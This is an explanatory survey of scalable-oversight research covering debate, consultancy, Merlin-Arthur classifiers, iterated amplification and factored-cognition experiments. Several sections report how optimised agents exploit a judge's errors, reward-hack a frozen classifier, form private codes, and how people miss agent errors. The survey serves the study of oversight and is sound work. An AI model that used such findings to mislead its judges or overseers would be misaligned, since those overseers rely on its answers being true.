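A judge might also learn from experience which selected facts to trust. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) train a classifier, Arthur, that sees only part of each image, called a feature. One program, Merlin, picks features meant to lead Arthur to the right class, and another, Morgana, picks features meant to lead it to the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which program picked a feature and may answer "Don't know". The names come from interactive proofs in complexity theory, where a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier.

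Morgana prevents Merlin and Arthur from using features as an arbitrary code. Suppose that pictures of boats and pictures of islands both contain sea and sky. Merlin could show Arthur sea whenever the picture is of a boat and sky whenever it is of an island. Arthur would soon classify every picture correctly, although neither feature distinguishes boats from islands. Morgana breaks this code by showing Arthur sky from a picture of a boat, which he would classify as an island. Arthur then learns to answer "Don't know" to both features, and Merlin has to find something that only boats have.

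Wäldchen and colleagues show that this also happens with real data. They trained a classifier, Arthur, on census records to accept only men, let Merlin reveal one fact per person, and penalised Merlin for revealing the person's sex. When they left Morgana out of training, Merlin revealed education for men and working hours for women, so the choice of fact revealed the person's sex. When they required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time and raised the penalty enough to keep sex hidden, accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

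Their main theorem connects chosen evidence to random evidence. The precision of a feature is the probability that a random image containing it belongs to the class that Merlin used it to indicate. A B-looking cell has a precision of 5/6, the same figure as for the random draw. The theorem gives a minimum for the average precision of Merlin's features, based on how Arthur performs against both players. If the classes are equally common, the minimum is

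1 − m − rs ÷ (1 − m + rs), where r = κ ÷ α.

Here m is the rate at which Arthur fails to give the right class on Merlin's features, and s is the rate at which Morgana fools Arthur. Each is the rate for the class where it is highest. The number α measures how well Morgana finds the features Merlin uses, relative to Merlin. If both error rates are 5% and κ and α are both 1, the average precision is at least 90%.

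The remaining term, κ, measures a property of the data that Wäldchen and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation. In their example, one class consists of six images with a single fish each and one image with six fruits. The other class has six images with a single fruit each and one image with all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. Arthur errs on only one image in seven, and Morgana can't fool him on more than that. Yet each individual fish appears once in each class, so its precision is 1/2, and finding it at random wouldn't help Arthur identify the class. κ is 6 for this dataset, and that value would lower the 90% minimum from the previous paragraph to 71%.

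Nobody can yet confirm that κ is small for a given real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues assumed that κ and α were modest in tests on pairs of handwritten digits (2 against 4, and 6 against 9), and the minimum precision they calculated was always below the precision they measured. The two were close when Arthur saw many pixels, but the minimum was far below the measured value when Arthur saw very few, as in the digit debates.

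The guarantee also holds in only one direction. A B-looking cell has a precision of 5/6, but if Arthur takes any such cell as proof of class B, Morgana can fool it on every class A image. If Arthur sees two cells, it can require a matching pair, which Merlin can always supply but Morgana never can.

Debate doesn't have the same guarantee, because the judge sees both sides' evidence together. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which each individual feature appears equally often in both classes, but any two features from the same image identify that image. Merlin and Arthur can agree on a code that always gives the right class, because whatever Morgana adds either changes nothing or identifies the image. This is a failure if the aim is to find features that explain the classification, but it is less of a problem for oversight, where the first concern is whether the verdict is right.

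The theorem makes no assumption about how Arthur reaches a decision, so in principle a person could take Arthur's place. That person would have to give the same answer to the same feature every time, regardless of mood or presentation, and be willing to say "Don't know". The experimenters would also need test cases with known answers to measure the two error rates, and a Morgana about as capable as Merlin. If Merlin were much better than Morgana at finding persuasive features, the person could pass every test against Morgana while relying on uninformative features.

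## Do the pixel results survive a stronger comparison?

The six-cell example suggests that a naive judge needs a second advocate more than a sceptical judge does. The 2018 digit experiment couldn't test this, because it had only a naive judge and no consultancy condition. A redesign posted in 2026 on LessWrong, a discussion forum, has both kinds of judge and compares debate with consultancy. Debate beat consultancy by roughly 5 to 23 percentage points when the judge was naive, but the advantage disappeared once the judge had learned from evidence chosen by the agents.

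### Four cells out of 36

The judge is again a small convolutional network. The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four of them. This allows 58,905 possible masks, few enough for a computer to try them all. Four cells cover a ninth of the image, much more than the six pixels out of 784 used in 2018, so the two sets of accuracy figures aren't comparable.

The images came from MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The experimenters also made a "whitened" version of each collection, in which all ten classes have the same average image and no correlations between pixels. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values can do no better than guess on the whitened images, so the judge has to use more complicated patterns.

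In 2018, the experimenters told one player to be honest and the other to lie. Here the agent picks its own answer, and the main measure is selection accuracy, or how often that answer is correct. Selection accuracy matters most because a developer who trains an agent this way will later rely on its answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) likewise argues that judge accuracy, the usual measure in debate experiments, is the wrong one for alignment.

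In the consultancy condition, the agent names a class and shows the four cells that make the judge most confident in it. This is a harder comparison for debate than the usual coin-toss baseline, in which selection accuracy is 50% whatever the judge does. *Open consultancy* uses that term for the version in which the agent chooses its answer, and argues that it can work even with an AI that may be scheming, provided that training makes the AI's answers and justifications as convincing as possible. The frozen-judge results below cover a case in which the most convincing answer is often not the true one.

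In debate, a proposer agent names a class and a critic agent tries to lower the judge's confidence in it. Each picks two of the four cells. In the two-turn version, the proposer reveals both of its cells, then the critic reveals both of its own. In the four-turn version, they take turns revealing one cell at a time.

### Three ways to combine the same scores

The first set of experiments used a frozen judge trained on random masks, as in 2018. Because a computer can run this judge on every mask, the agents need no training. Each image yields 58,905 sets of class probabilities, one for each mask, and each protocol is a different rule for turning them into an answer.

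The consultant picks the class with the highest probability on any single mask. The proposer picks the class that ends up with the highest probability when the proposer chooses two cells to raise it and the critic chooses two to lower it. As a baseline, the experimenters averaged each class's probability over all the masks and picked the class with the highest average. The table gives the results in per cent. The first two columns show ordinary classification accuracy, and the others show how often each rule picks the right class.

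| Images | Classifier that sees everything | Judge, one random mask | Average over all masks | Consultancy | Debate, two turns | Debate, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 99.7 | 58.0 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.5 | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.5 | 79.6 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 97.0 | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.3 | 73.6 |
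| CIFAR-10 | 70.9 | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 69.6 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 40.3 |

Debate beats consultancy in every row, and that comparison alone would make the study look like a clear success for debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found a similar contrast with language models in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Judges answered more accurately when they heard models optimised to win debates, but the researchers found no such relationship for consultants optimised to persuade.

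The averaging column makes the debate result less impressive. Averaging needs no opponent and no skill in choosing evidence, yet it beats debate on three of the six rows and nearly matches it on the others. It works because the masks together cover the whole image, four cells at a time, and the errors on individual masks largely cancel out. On MNIST, averaging raises the judge's accuracy from 60.6% to 93.5%. The 2018 experiment could not have shown this because its only baseline was a single random mask.

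None of the three rules comes close to the accuracy that four cells allow. The experimenters also tried a helper that always shows the mask that most favours the answer of the full classifier, which sees the whole image. With this helper, the judge came within 2.3 points of the full classifier on all six variants. On whitened FashionMNIST, it reached 96.8%, compared with 73.6% for the better form of debate. So for almost every image that the full classifier gets right, some set of four cells would lead the judge to the right class. The agents don't reliably name that class because they are rewarded for the judge's confidence, which is often higher for a wrong class.

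### Making the agents weaker

Agents that search every mask are unrealistically strong, so the experimenters also varied how hard the agents optimise. They used quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks the options in a trusted distribution and picks at random from the top few per cent, instead of always taking the best (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

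Quantilizing limits the harm from a bad scoring rule. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of options makes each option at most ten times as likely as the trusted distribution does, so its expected harm is at most ten times as high. If one mask in a thousand misleads the judge, an agent that draws from the top 10% of masks will show a misleading one at most 1% of the time, while an agent that always picks the highest-scoring mask might show one every time.

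The six-cell example shows why this can make an agent more honest. Suppose an image of class A has five A-looking cells and one B-looking cell, and a consultant may show the naive judge one cell. At full strength, the consultant can argue for either class equally well, because one cell makes the judge 5/6 sure of A and another makes it 5/6 sure of B. If the consultant has to draw at random from the two best cells for its claim, the judge's average confidence in A is still 5/6 when the consultant argues for A, but its average confidence in B falls to 1/2 when the consultant argues for B, because only one cell supports the false claim. If the consultant draws from all six cells, the averages are 13/18 for A and 5/18 for B.

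In the image study, the consultant names the class with the highest average score over the k masks that best support it, and draws one of those masks at random. This is the consultant in the table when k is 1 and the averaging baseline when k is 58,905. The experimenters didn't also randomise the class, because that would have mixed random labels into the answers.

As the consultant grew stronger, its selection accuracy fell on all six variants, by 3.1 points (MNIST) to 22.8 points (whitened MNIST). Accuracy in debates between equally strong agents stayed roughly level and ended between 4.0 points below the averaging baseline and 1.8 points above it. Even at the agent strength that gave its best result, debate beat averaging by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six variants.

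Judge accuracy, by contrast, rose on five of the six variants as the consultant learned to pick clearer evidence, then fell as the consultant began to exploit the judge's errors. The peak came 78% to 95% of the way to full strength. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two patterns in theory. As a system optimises an imperfect score harder, its true performance may improve and then deteriorate, or may decline from the start. Here judge accuracy followed the first pattern while the agent's own answers followed the second. An experimenter who tracked only judge accuracy would have seen improvement for most of the range and missed the decline in the agent's answers.

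The two measures also diverged when one debater was stronger than the other. A stronger critic made the proposer's answer slightly more likely to be true in nearly every case, but it made the judge's verdict less accurate, because half of the evidence came from an agent trying to lower the judge's confidence in that answer.

Quantilizers are an imperfect model of weak agents. In debate, a quantilizer chooses its moves partly at random but calculates exactly how the random play that follows is likely to go. A weak human debater also makes mistakes in planning, and the mismatch between the two grows with the number of turns.

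### Does the opponent do more than limit reward hacking?

The experimenters conclude that, with a frozen judge, the critic mainly prevents reward hacking. A consultant controls all four cells and can assemble the rare combination that fools the judge, whereas a proposer controls only two, and the critic will spoil any combination that depends on the others. This explains why debate stays near the averaging baseline while consultancy falls below it. If the exchange of evidence also helped the judge solve harder problems, as the complexity theory behind debate suggests, we might expect debate to beat averaging by a wide margin.

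The conclusion is reasonable, but the two explanations are hard to separate in a game without words. A critic who reveals a cell that doesn't fit the claim both spoils a misleading combination and refutes a lie, which is what debate is supposed to make easy. Preventing a loss of 20 points would also be valuable if human judges had similar weaknesses.

Averaging works here because random cells usually point towards the right class, so it may not work outside such images. The experimenters give the example of a question about a book, where a few random lines would rarely help and an average over many readers of random lines might favour a wrong answer. Debate might easily beat averaging there, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

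### A judge that learns from the game

If the critic helps only by protecting a naive judge, its advantage should shrink when the judge learns how agents choose evidence. The experimenters tested this with protocol-trained judges. For each training image, the agents searched for their best play against the judge as trained so far, and the program then showed the judge the resulting cells and adjusted it towards the correct class.

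Searching all the masks at every step would have been too slow, so each protocol searched only 1,296 candidate plays per image. The consultant chose from 1,296 random masks. In two-turn debate, the proposer considered 36 pairs of cells and the critic considered 36 replies to each. In four-turn debate, the agents considered six cells at each turn. Searching the same number of plays doesn't give the agents equal control, because the consultant picks the best complete mask while the proposer has to allow for the critic's replies.

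Each debate judge also had a shuffled control, a second judge trained on the same kind of game that could not tell which agent had revealed which cell. If judges learn something from the contest itself, the debate judge should do better than its control.

When judges saw only the cells and not the proposer's claim, as in 2018, this information raised their accuracy on MNIST from 87.0% to 92.3% in two-turn debates with a pure critic, and from 73.7% to 85.2% in four-turn debates. But consultancy reached 95.8% without it. And the debate judges may have used the information only to work out which digit the proposer was defending.

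The experimenters therefore also trained judges that saw the claim. This is closer to real oversight, where a person knows the AI's answer. The table shows these judges' accuracy in per cent. The scoring rules, explained below, differ in what the critic has to do.

| Protocol | MNIST | MNIST, shuffled control | Whitened FashionMNIST | Whitened FashionMNIST, shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
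| Consultancy | 94.4 | – | 75.5 | – |
| Two turns, pure critic | 93.3 | 94.1 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| Two turns, symmetric | 94.0 | 93.3 | 76.1 | 74.3 |
| Two turns, critic answers last | 94.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Four turns, pure critic | 88.9 | 87.9 | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| Four turns, symmetric | 88.3 | 88.1 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Four turns, critic answers last | 88.8 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 66.0 |

Two-turn debate does about as well as consultancy, and the shuffled controls do about as well as the debate judges. With only one judge per configuration, a difference of a point or so could easily be due to chance. The result fits what the six-cell example suggested about sceptical judges.

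These judges had mostly learned to believe the agent. Their accuracy matched the agent's selection accuracy to within 0.13 points in every row, so they almost always endorsed the claim. But training penalised them for accepting false claims that the cells could have exposed, so they gave lower scores to claims that didn't fit the cells, and the agent did better by naming classes that did. The judges still accepted some lies. On whitened FashionMNIST, about a quarter of the consultant's claims were false, although it had the whole image.

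The results also depend on what the judges are trained to predict. In an earlier attempt, the experimenters trained them only to say whether the proposer's claim was correct. Training error fell steadily, but selection accuracy collapsed to about 10%, the level of random guessing, for ten of the thirteen judges. This is probably because a judge can be accurate by rejecting every claim when nearly all claims are false, and if every claim gets the same low score, the agent gets no extra reward for finding the true one. The judges that worked gave a probability for each of the ten classes.

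### When both debaters give the same answer

A pure critic can attack any answer without defending one, which may leave the judge with too little confidence in a correct claim. Under the symmetric rule, the critic therefore also names a class, right after the proposer does. The proposer's score is the judge's probability for the proposer's class minus its probability for the critic's class.

This creates a different problem, because if the proposer has named a class that would beat every rival, the critic's best response is to name the same one. If both say 5, the score is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 when the cells make the judge 90% sure of a 5, and 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 when they make it 20% sure. Neither agent has any reason to prefer one set of cells over another, so they might as well choose cells at random.

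When the MNIST judges couldn't see the claims, the agents' answers under the symmetric rule were right 88% to 94% of the time, but the judges were right only about 58% of the time, slightly below the frozen judge's 60.6% with random masks. The table above doesn't show this problem because the judges there could read the claim and adopt it.

Forcing the debaters to disagree would prevent this in a ten-class game, but with free-form answers an experimenter would need a reliable way to tell whether two differently worded answers differ in meaning. The redesign instead has the critic name its class only after all four cells are visible. The critic can still agree with the proposer, but the proposer can't count on that while choosing cells, and weak evidence might let a rival class overtake the proposer's. The change raised judge accuracy in the hidden-claim games to 87.8% with two turns and 81.4%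 with four.

### Why more turns did not help

Four-turn debate did about five points worse than two-turn debate on MNIST and about nine points worse on whitened FashionMNIST, even though a longer exchange should in theory let a judge settle harder questions. The experimenters found no clear explanation. The shuffled controls show the same gap, so confusion about who revealed what can't be the main cause.

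The limited search is a plausible cause. With the frozen judge, where the agents searched every possible play, two and four turns gave nearly identical selection accuracy. With trained judges, a four-turn proposer chose from only six random cells at a time, while a two-turn proposer chose from 36 pairs. In a separate consultancy run on whitened FashionMNIST, cutting the search from 1,296 masks to 324 also lowered selection accuracy, from 76.6% to 73.6%. But the frozen and trained experiments differ in other ways too, and nobody has yet tested four turns with a wider search and a trained judge.

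### Adding one-bit arguments

The experimenters let each agent attach a 0 or a 1 to every cell it revealed, as a minimal substitute for words. The symbols had no preset meaning, so the judge had to learn one during training. Each version had a control that searched the same number of masks without symbols.

The symbols changed selection accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.4 points across consultancy and both lengths of debate, on whitened FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The agents used the symbols and the judge responded to them, but in debates, 70% to 87% of the information in the proposer's symbols was about which class it had claimed, which the judge already knew.

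This is weak evidence about debates in ordinary language, where words have meanings before the debate begins. The experimenters also point out that a judge with unlimited computing power but a restricted view could itself work out the arguments from the evidence. Arguments should help most when the judge has the evidence but can't do all the reasoning, and experiments that hide most of an image are poorly suited to studying such cases.

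### Should the judge be frozen?

Experiments with frozen and trained judges give opposite impressions of debate, so it matters which test is fairer. Irving and colleagues froze their judge because training it alongside the agents "assumes knowledge of the truth at game time". The 2026 experimenters trained theirs because the theory of debate assumes a judge limited only in computing power, with no biases for agents to exploit. They argue that if debate wins only with a biased judge, it may be winning for the wrong reason.

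The objection to training is partly about supervision. The redesign scored its judges on test images whose labels had played no part in training, but training the judges still required correct labels for many similar images. The experimenters describe their training loop as gradient descent on a single function, because the agents have no parameters of their own and only search for the play the judge scores best. In effect, the judge and the search form one image classifier that learns from labels. Its high accuracy therefore comes partly from ordinary supervised learning, which isn't available for questions that nobody can answer.

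Joint training can also produce the private codes that Milli and colleagues tried to prevent. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case on MNIST, in which one network selected a single pixel and another named the digit from it with 96% accuracy. The first network had recognised the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. Agents in the redesign try to raise the judge's confidence rather than transmit the truth, so they have less reason to develop such a code. But the proposers' use of symbols to repeat their claims shows that conventions can emerge, and the study didn't check whether the positions of the cells had also become a convention.

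Jethani and colleagues proposed a remedy much like the frozen judge, an evaluator that learns from random subsets of the input, but it doesn't solve the problem either. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found two simple ways to encode the label in the words selected from a text, and both earned optimal scores from such an evaluator. Freezing the judge keeps it from learning a new code, but agents can still find the weaknesses it already has.

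The theoretical argument for training the judge on debates is sound but limited. Under the theorem linking debate to PSPACE, "we can choose a polynomial time judge" that makes debate work for any problem in that class. A classifier trained on random masks was not chosen for debate, so its results can neither confirm nor refute the theorem. But a small network trained on debates may also be far from the best possible judge. The experimenters acknowledge that larger networks and more complex images might let a judge benefit from debate in ways theirs could not.

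Human oversight doesn't allow such a free choice of judge. Irving and colleagues ask whether people are above the threshold of judging ability at which debate starts to work. People know that debaters are partisan and can learn from feedback, so they're unlikely to be as naive as the frozen classifier. But they also have biases, and the 2026 experimenters concede that their trained judge isn't a realistic way of using human judgment. The frozen results may therefore be more useful for understanding how debate could protect people from manipulation, although letting agents search every possible piece of evidence probably overstates the danger. A closer test would be to train a judge on debates with known answers, freeze it, and then use it on a different kind of image. A developer would likewise have to rely on judging ability transferring from questions people can check to questions they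 can't.

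## What replaces the human in amplification experiments?

In amplification, the overseer splits questions and combines the answers instead of judging a debate. When Christiano and colleagues tested amplification in 2018, they gave both jobs to a hand-written program, which they call H. H contains a correct rule for splitting every question it receives and applies that rule without error, so their experiments test amplification with an ideal overseer.

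### The training loop

The learner, X, is a neural network that starts out answering at random. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H receives a question and sends X a subquestion. After getting the reply, H sends the next subquestion, and after a fixed number of these it gives its answer. The computer records every decision H makes.
2. A second network, H′, learns from these records to predict H's subquestions and answers.
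3. H′ takes H's place and, with help from X, answers many more questions.
4. X learns to give the same answers directly, without subquestions.

H′ would matter most if H were a person, whose time is expensive. H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to answer the questions directly.

X learns to answer the easiest questions first. H can answer these without help, and X learns to copy H's answers. H can then use X's answers to work out slightly harder questions, which X also learns to answer. Training uses no answer key, so the only definition of a good answer is the way H splits questions and combines the results.

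### A worked example

One of the paper's five tasks uses a permutation, a rule σ that sends each number in a list to a number in the same list, with no two numbers going to the same place. Here is one with eight numbers:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

The learner has to say where a number ends up after k applications of the rule, written σᵏ(x). H can't see the whole table, but it can look up one entry at a time and always gets the right value. For longer journeys it cuts the number of applications in half, adding one look-up if the number is odd:

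σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Suppose the question is where 1 ends up after five applications of σ. H queries X for where 1 goes after two applications, and X returns 6. H then queries X for where 6 goes after two, and X returns 7. Finally, H looks up σ(7) and outputs 8. X can answer these queries because it learned from H's earlier answers to questions about two applications, which H found with look-ups alone (σ(1) = 4 and σ(4) = 6). Once X has learned to handle five applications, H can handle eleven. X takes 1 to 8 and then 8 to 6, and a final look-up gives 2.

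In the experiment, the permutations grew to 64 numbers and the questions to 63 applications of a permutation. But H never did more than halve a number, pass one reply into the next question, and look up an entry or two.

On some tasks, H can detect some of X's mistakes. To find the distance between two points in a network, H queries X for the first stop on the route and checks that a direct link to that stop exists. If it doesn't, H returns a question mark instead of a number. The permutation rule has no such check, so if X wrongly returned 2 as the result of applying the permutation twice to 1, H would continue from 2 and answer 5.

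### Thousands of demonstrations instead of millions

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained networks on correct answers to the same questions, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task (7,000 for permutations). It solved all five tasks with at worst a modest increase in training steps, though each question took about twice as much computation because the system had to produce its own training answers.

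This is encouraging because the expert did hundreds of times less work than an expert who had to supply every answer, and training stayed stable although X was learning from answers it had helped to produce. But the rules H′ had to imitate were very simple. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations, since predicting how a person would split a question might take a high-quality language model.

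### Weak in a different way from a classifier

Like the classifier that judged digits from six pixels, H does not see the whole input. However, H chooses its own look-ups, whereas the debaters chose the classifier's pixels. The classifier also often misread the pixels it was shown, while H makes no mistakes within a step and is weak only in that each step is small and local. X has no training incentive to mislead H, because it is trained to match the combined answers rather than to win approval.

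The amplification experiment has no overseer errors, so unlike the digit experiment, it could not show what happens when agents exploit them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results provide no evidence on "whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

They do give reasons to expect that people can split questions into useful parts. Someone comparing two designs for a transit system could ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks, then divide cost into construction and maintenance. The division need not be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies of itself if together they do 10% better than one. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, which copies of X would not have. This makes it plausible that splitting often helps, but training can continue only if splitting helps again each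 time X improves.

### What a small error rate does

Suppose a person takes over H's role in the permutation task. A question about 32 applications splits into two questions about 16, four about 8, eight about 4 and sixteen about 2. Including the original question, that makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 steps. A wrong number at any step makes the final answer wrong, unless a later error cancels it. If the person gets each step right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability about p³¹.

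| Error rate per step | Final answer right, one person per step | Final answer right, majority of three people per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the program H) | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 73% | 99% |
| 5% | 20% | 80% |

The learner's own errors add up in a similar way, and Christiano and colleagues did observe this. Even when H made no mistakes, accuracy fell slightly from each level of difficulty to the next, because a correct answer at one level requires several correct answers from the level below.

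The calculation is too pessimistic for many ordinary questions. A traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali can usually still make the right choice if one flight price is slightly wrong, and may notice an absurd price. But the calculation is too optimistic in assuming that errors are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes repeated exposure, where more steps give more chances to fail, from contamination, where a system keeps a wrong result and uses it again. The table covers only repeated exposure. In amplification, X would also learn the overseer's mistakes and repeat them wherever the same subquestion came up.

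The third column depends even more on independence, since a majority vote can't correct a misunderstanding that all three people share. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for research on AI safety itself in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Ten papers may each suggest that a new model is safe, but if all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they provide much less evidence than ten independent results. They also object that amplification and debate assume a person can judge every subtask clearly and correctly. H can do this only because it was designed to, and they argue that some subtasks will still be hard enough for human experts to disagree.

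### People who see one step

Ought, a research organisation, spent several years testing whether people could work in such small pieces. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy can delegate to 100 more, and so on, which questions could you still not answer?

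An early trial gave discouraging results. Goldhaber and Evans's *solving math problems by relay* describes how 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles in late 2018, each for ten minutes before handing over to someone new. They solved four of the 40 puzzles they started. In the longest chain, one faulty line of code went uncorrected through 41 people, probably because nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find it. One participant recalled sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading earlier notes, and making the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans draw few conclusions because the participants were inexperienced and many of the puzzles got little attention.

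Ought (2020) ran a more controlled test with film reviews. An expert read a review, made a true or false claim about it and built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. A single judge could therefore stop a false claim, but could also reject a true one by mistake.

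| What the judges saw | Accuracy | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 69% | 91% | 42% |

These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. Ought chose the cut-offs for passing a step after seeing the results. Other cut-offs lowered accuracy in the last row to 59% or 55%, while rejecting every claim would have given 51%. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

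One false claim in Ought's experiment was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", and the evidence that they were adults was scattered through the review, so no short quotation could rebut the claim. Under one fixed cut-off, Ought wrongly accepted nine claims, eight of them because judges overlooked missing evidence. It wrongly rejected twelve, and the experts' mistakes in building the argument contributed substantially to eight of those. The experts had read the whole review, so even people with all the information may break a question down badly.

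### Judging a book from its summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A fixed algorithm cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until one summary remained, usually after three rounds of combining.

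People supervised every level by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two summaries the model wrote. Above the lowest level, they compared a summary only with the shorter summaries it was based on. Each judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much if they had read the entire book.

Two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, as did some human-written summaries, but the model's average was well below the human average. Its whole-book summaries also scored lower than its work on any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level.

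In one error, the model wrote that a man in *Pride and Prejudice* had asked for the heroine's hand in marriage. The chapter makes clear that he was asking for a dance, but the model saw only the passage where he asks for her hand. An overseer at the next level, who sees the summary and not the book, cannot correct this. Unlike H, whose look-ups were always right, these overseers got their facts from the model they were supervising. Some information, such as a clue in a mystery or a slow build-up of resentment, may also be lost because it doesn't look important in any single passage.

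### When the model does the splitting

In the book experiment, people no longer had to find the decomposition, and later work has gone further. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) has people inspect and repair a procedure that language models carry out. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that human decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks and proposes models that learn to do it. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), still includes the general idea of reducing questions that are too hard to supervise to ones that people can hopefully supervise. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

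Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, nearly reverse the roles of 2018. A language model splits the question and combines the answers, and people answer the parts about which the model is least confident. On questions that were hard for the model, accuracy rose by 25 points for reading comprehension but fell by about 42 points for graduate-level science, although each figure rests on a few dozen questions at most. Accuracy didn't change on three tests of spotting deception. The model had split those conversations by topic and written subquestions about gardening advice, for instance, but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people could answer every part perfectly without settling the original question.

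*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, required the model to explain how each part bears on the overall question. Across 416 people judging 3,957 items, delegation was associated with a small rise in accuracy, from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on items that the model alone got wrong, people's accuracy was 21.8% with delegation and 36.2% without. The comparison is observational, so delegation may not be the only cause. Still, on one dataset the model had filled in answers to 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its work, and they came to share more of its errors, which a majority vote can't remove.

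Showing people the steps doesn't guarantee they will find the faulty one either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people reading a list of an AI agent's actions missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display made people faster and more confident but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

In most of the experiments in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, a language model plays the user. It has a full list of requirements for a website and instructions to act like a non-expert. The system breaks the request for the website into a tree of small choices, and the user picks or ranks options, or replies "don't care" or "don't know". With another model, GPT-5, writing the specification, the result met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. One real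 person tried ten cases, and the specifications again improved as the choices accumulated, but the experimenters had supplied that person's requirements too.

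## What happens when the judge cannot read the text?

Irving and colleagues devised a cat-or-dog game alongside the digit experiment. Two people argue in words about a photograph that a third, the judge, can't see. Each debater may reveal one pixel during the whole debate. They can also draw rectangles on the picture, and the judge sees these on a blank background.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that, so he says the picture shows a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice draws a thin rectangle and replies that a blade of grass would leave some green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob then has to lie again to defend his claim. Eventually the two disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it.

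The debaters often don't need to reveal a pixel. If Alice calls a pixel green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can win immediately by using his one reveal on it. If he doesn't, he has in effect conceded the point. The threat of revealing one pixel can therefore support any number of claims, whereas the classifier in the digit game learned only what its six pixels showed. Irving and colleagues played informally, found it "extremely difficult to lie", and left formal tests to later work. They also suggested a text version in which the debaters argue about a hidden Wikipedia page and may reveal one word.

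### Stories instead of pictures

Researchers who took up the idea replaced Wikipedia pages with stories and single words with quotations. The stories came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test whether language models could understand long texts. It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the texts are science fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books.

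The questions were checked in a way that happens to suit debate. Five people tried each question with only 45 seconds to skim or search the text, and another three or five answered it after reading everything. If most of the hurried readers got a question wrong, it went into a subset called HARD, which is about half of the dataset. A majority vote of three new readers with unlimited time was right on 89.1% of HARD questions, so most of these questions can be answered by reading carefully but usually not by skimming. The three or five who read everything during checking also marked each question's most tempting wrong option, which debate experimenters generally give to the dishonest side.

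Some HARD questions can be answered without understanding the whole story. Readers rated a sentence or two as enough context about 19% of the time. A single quotation could settle a debate on these questions, so Michael and colleagues left them out.

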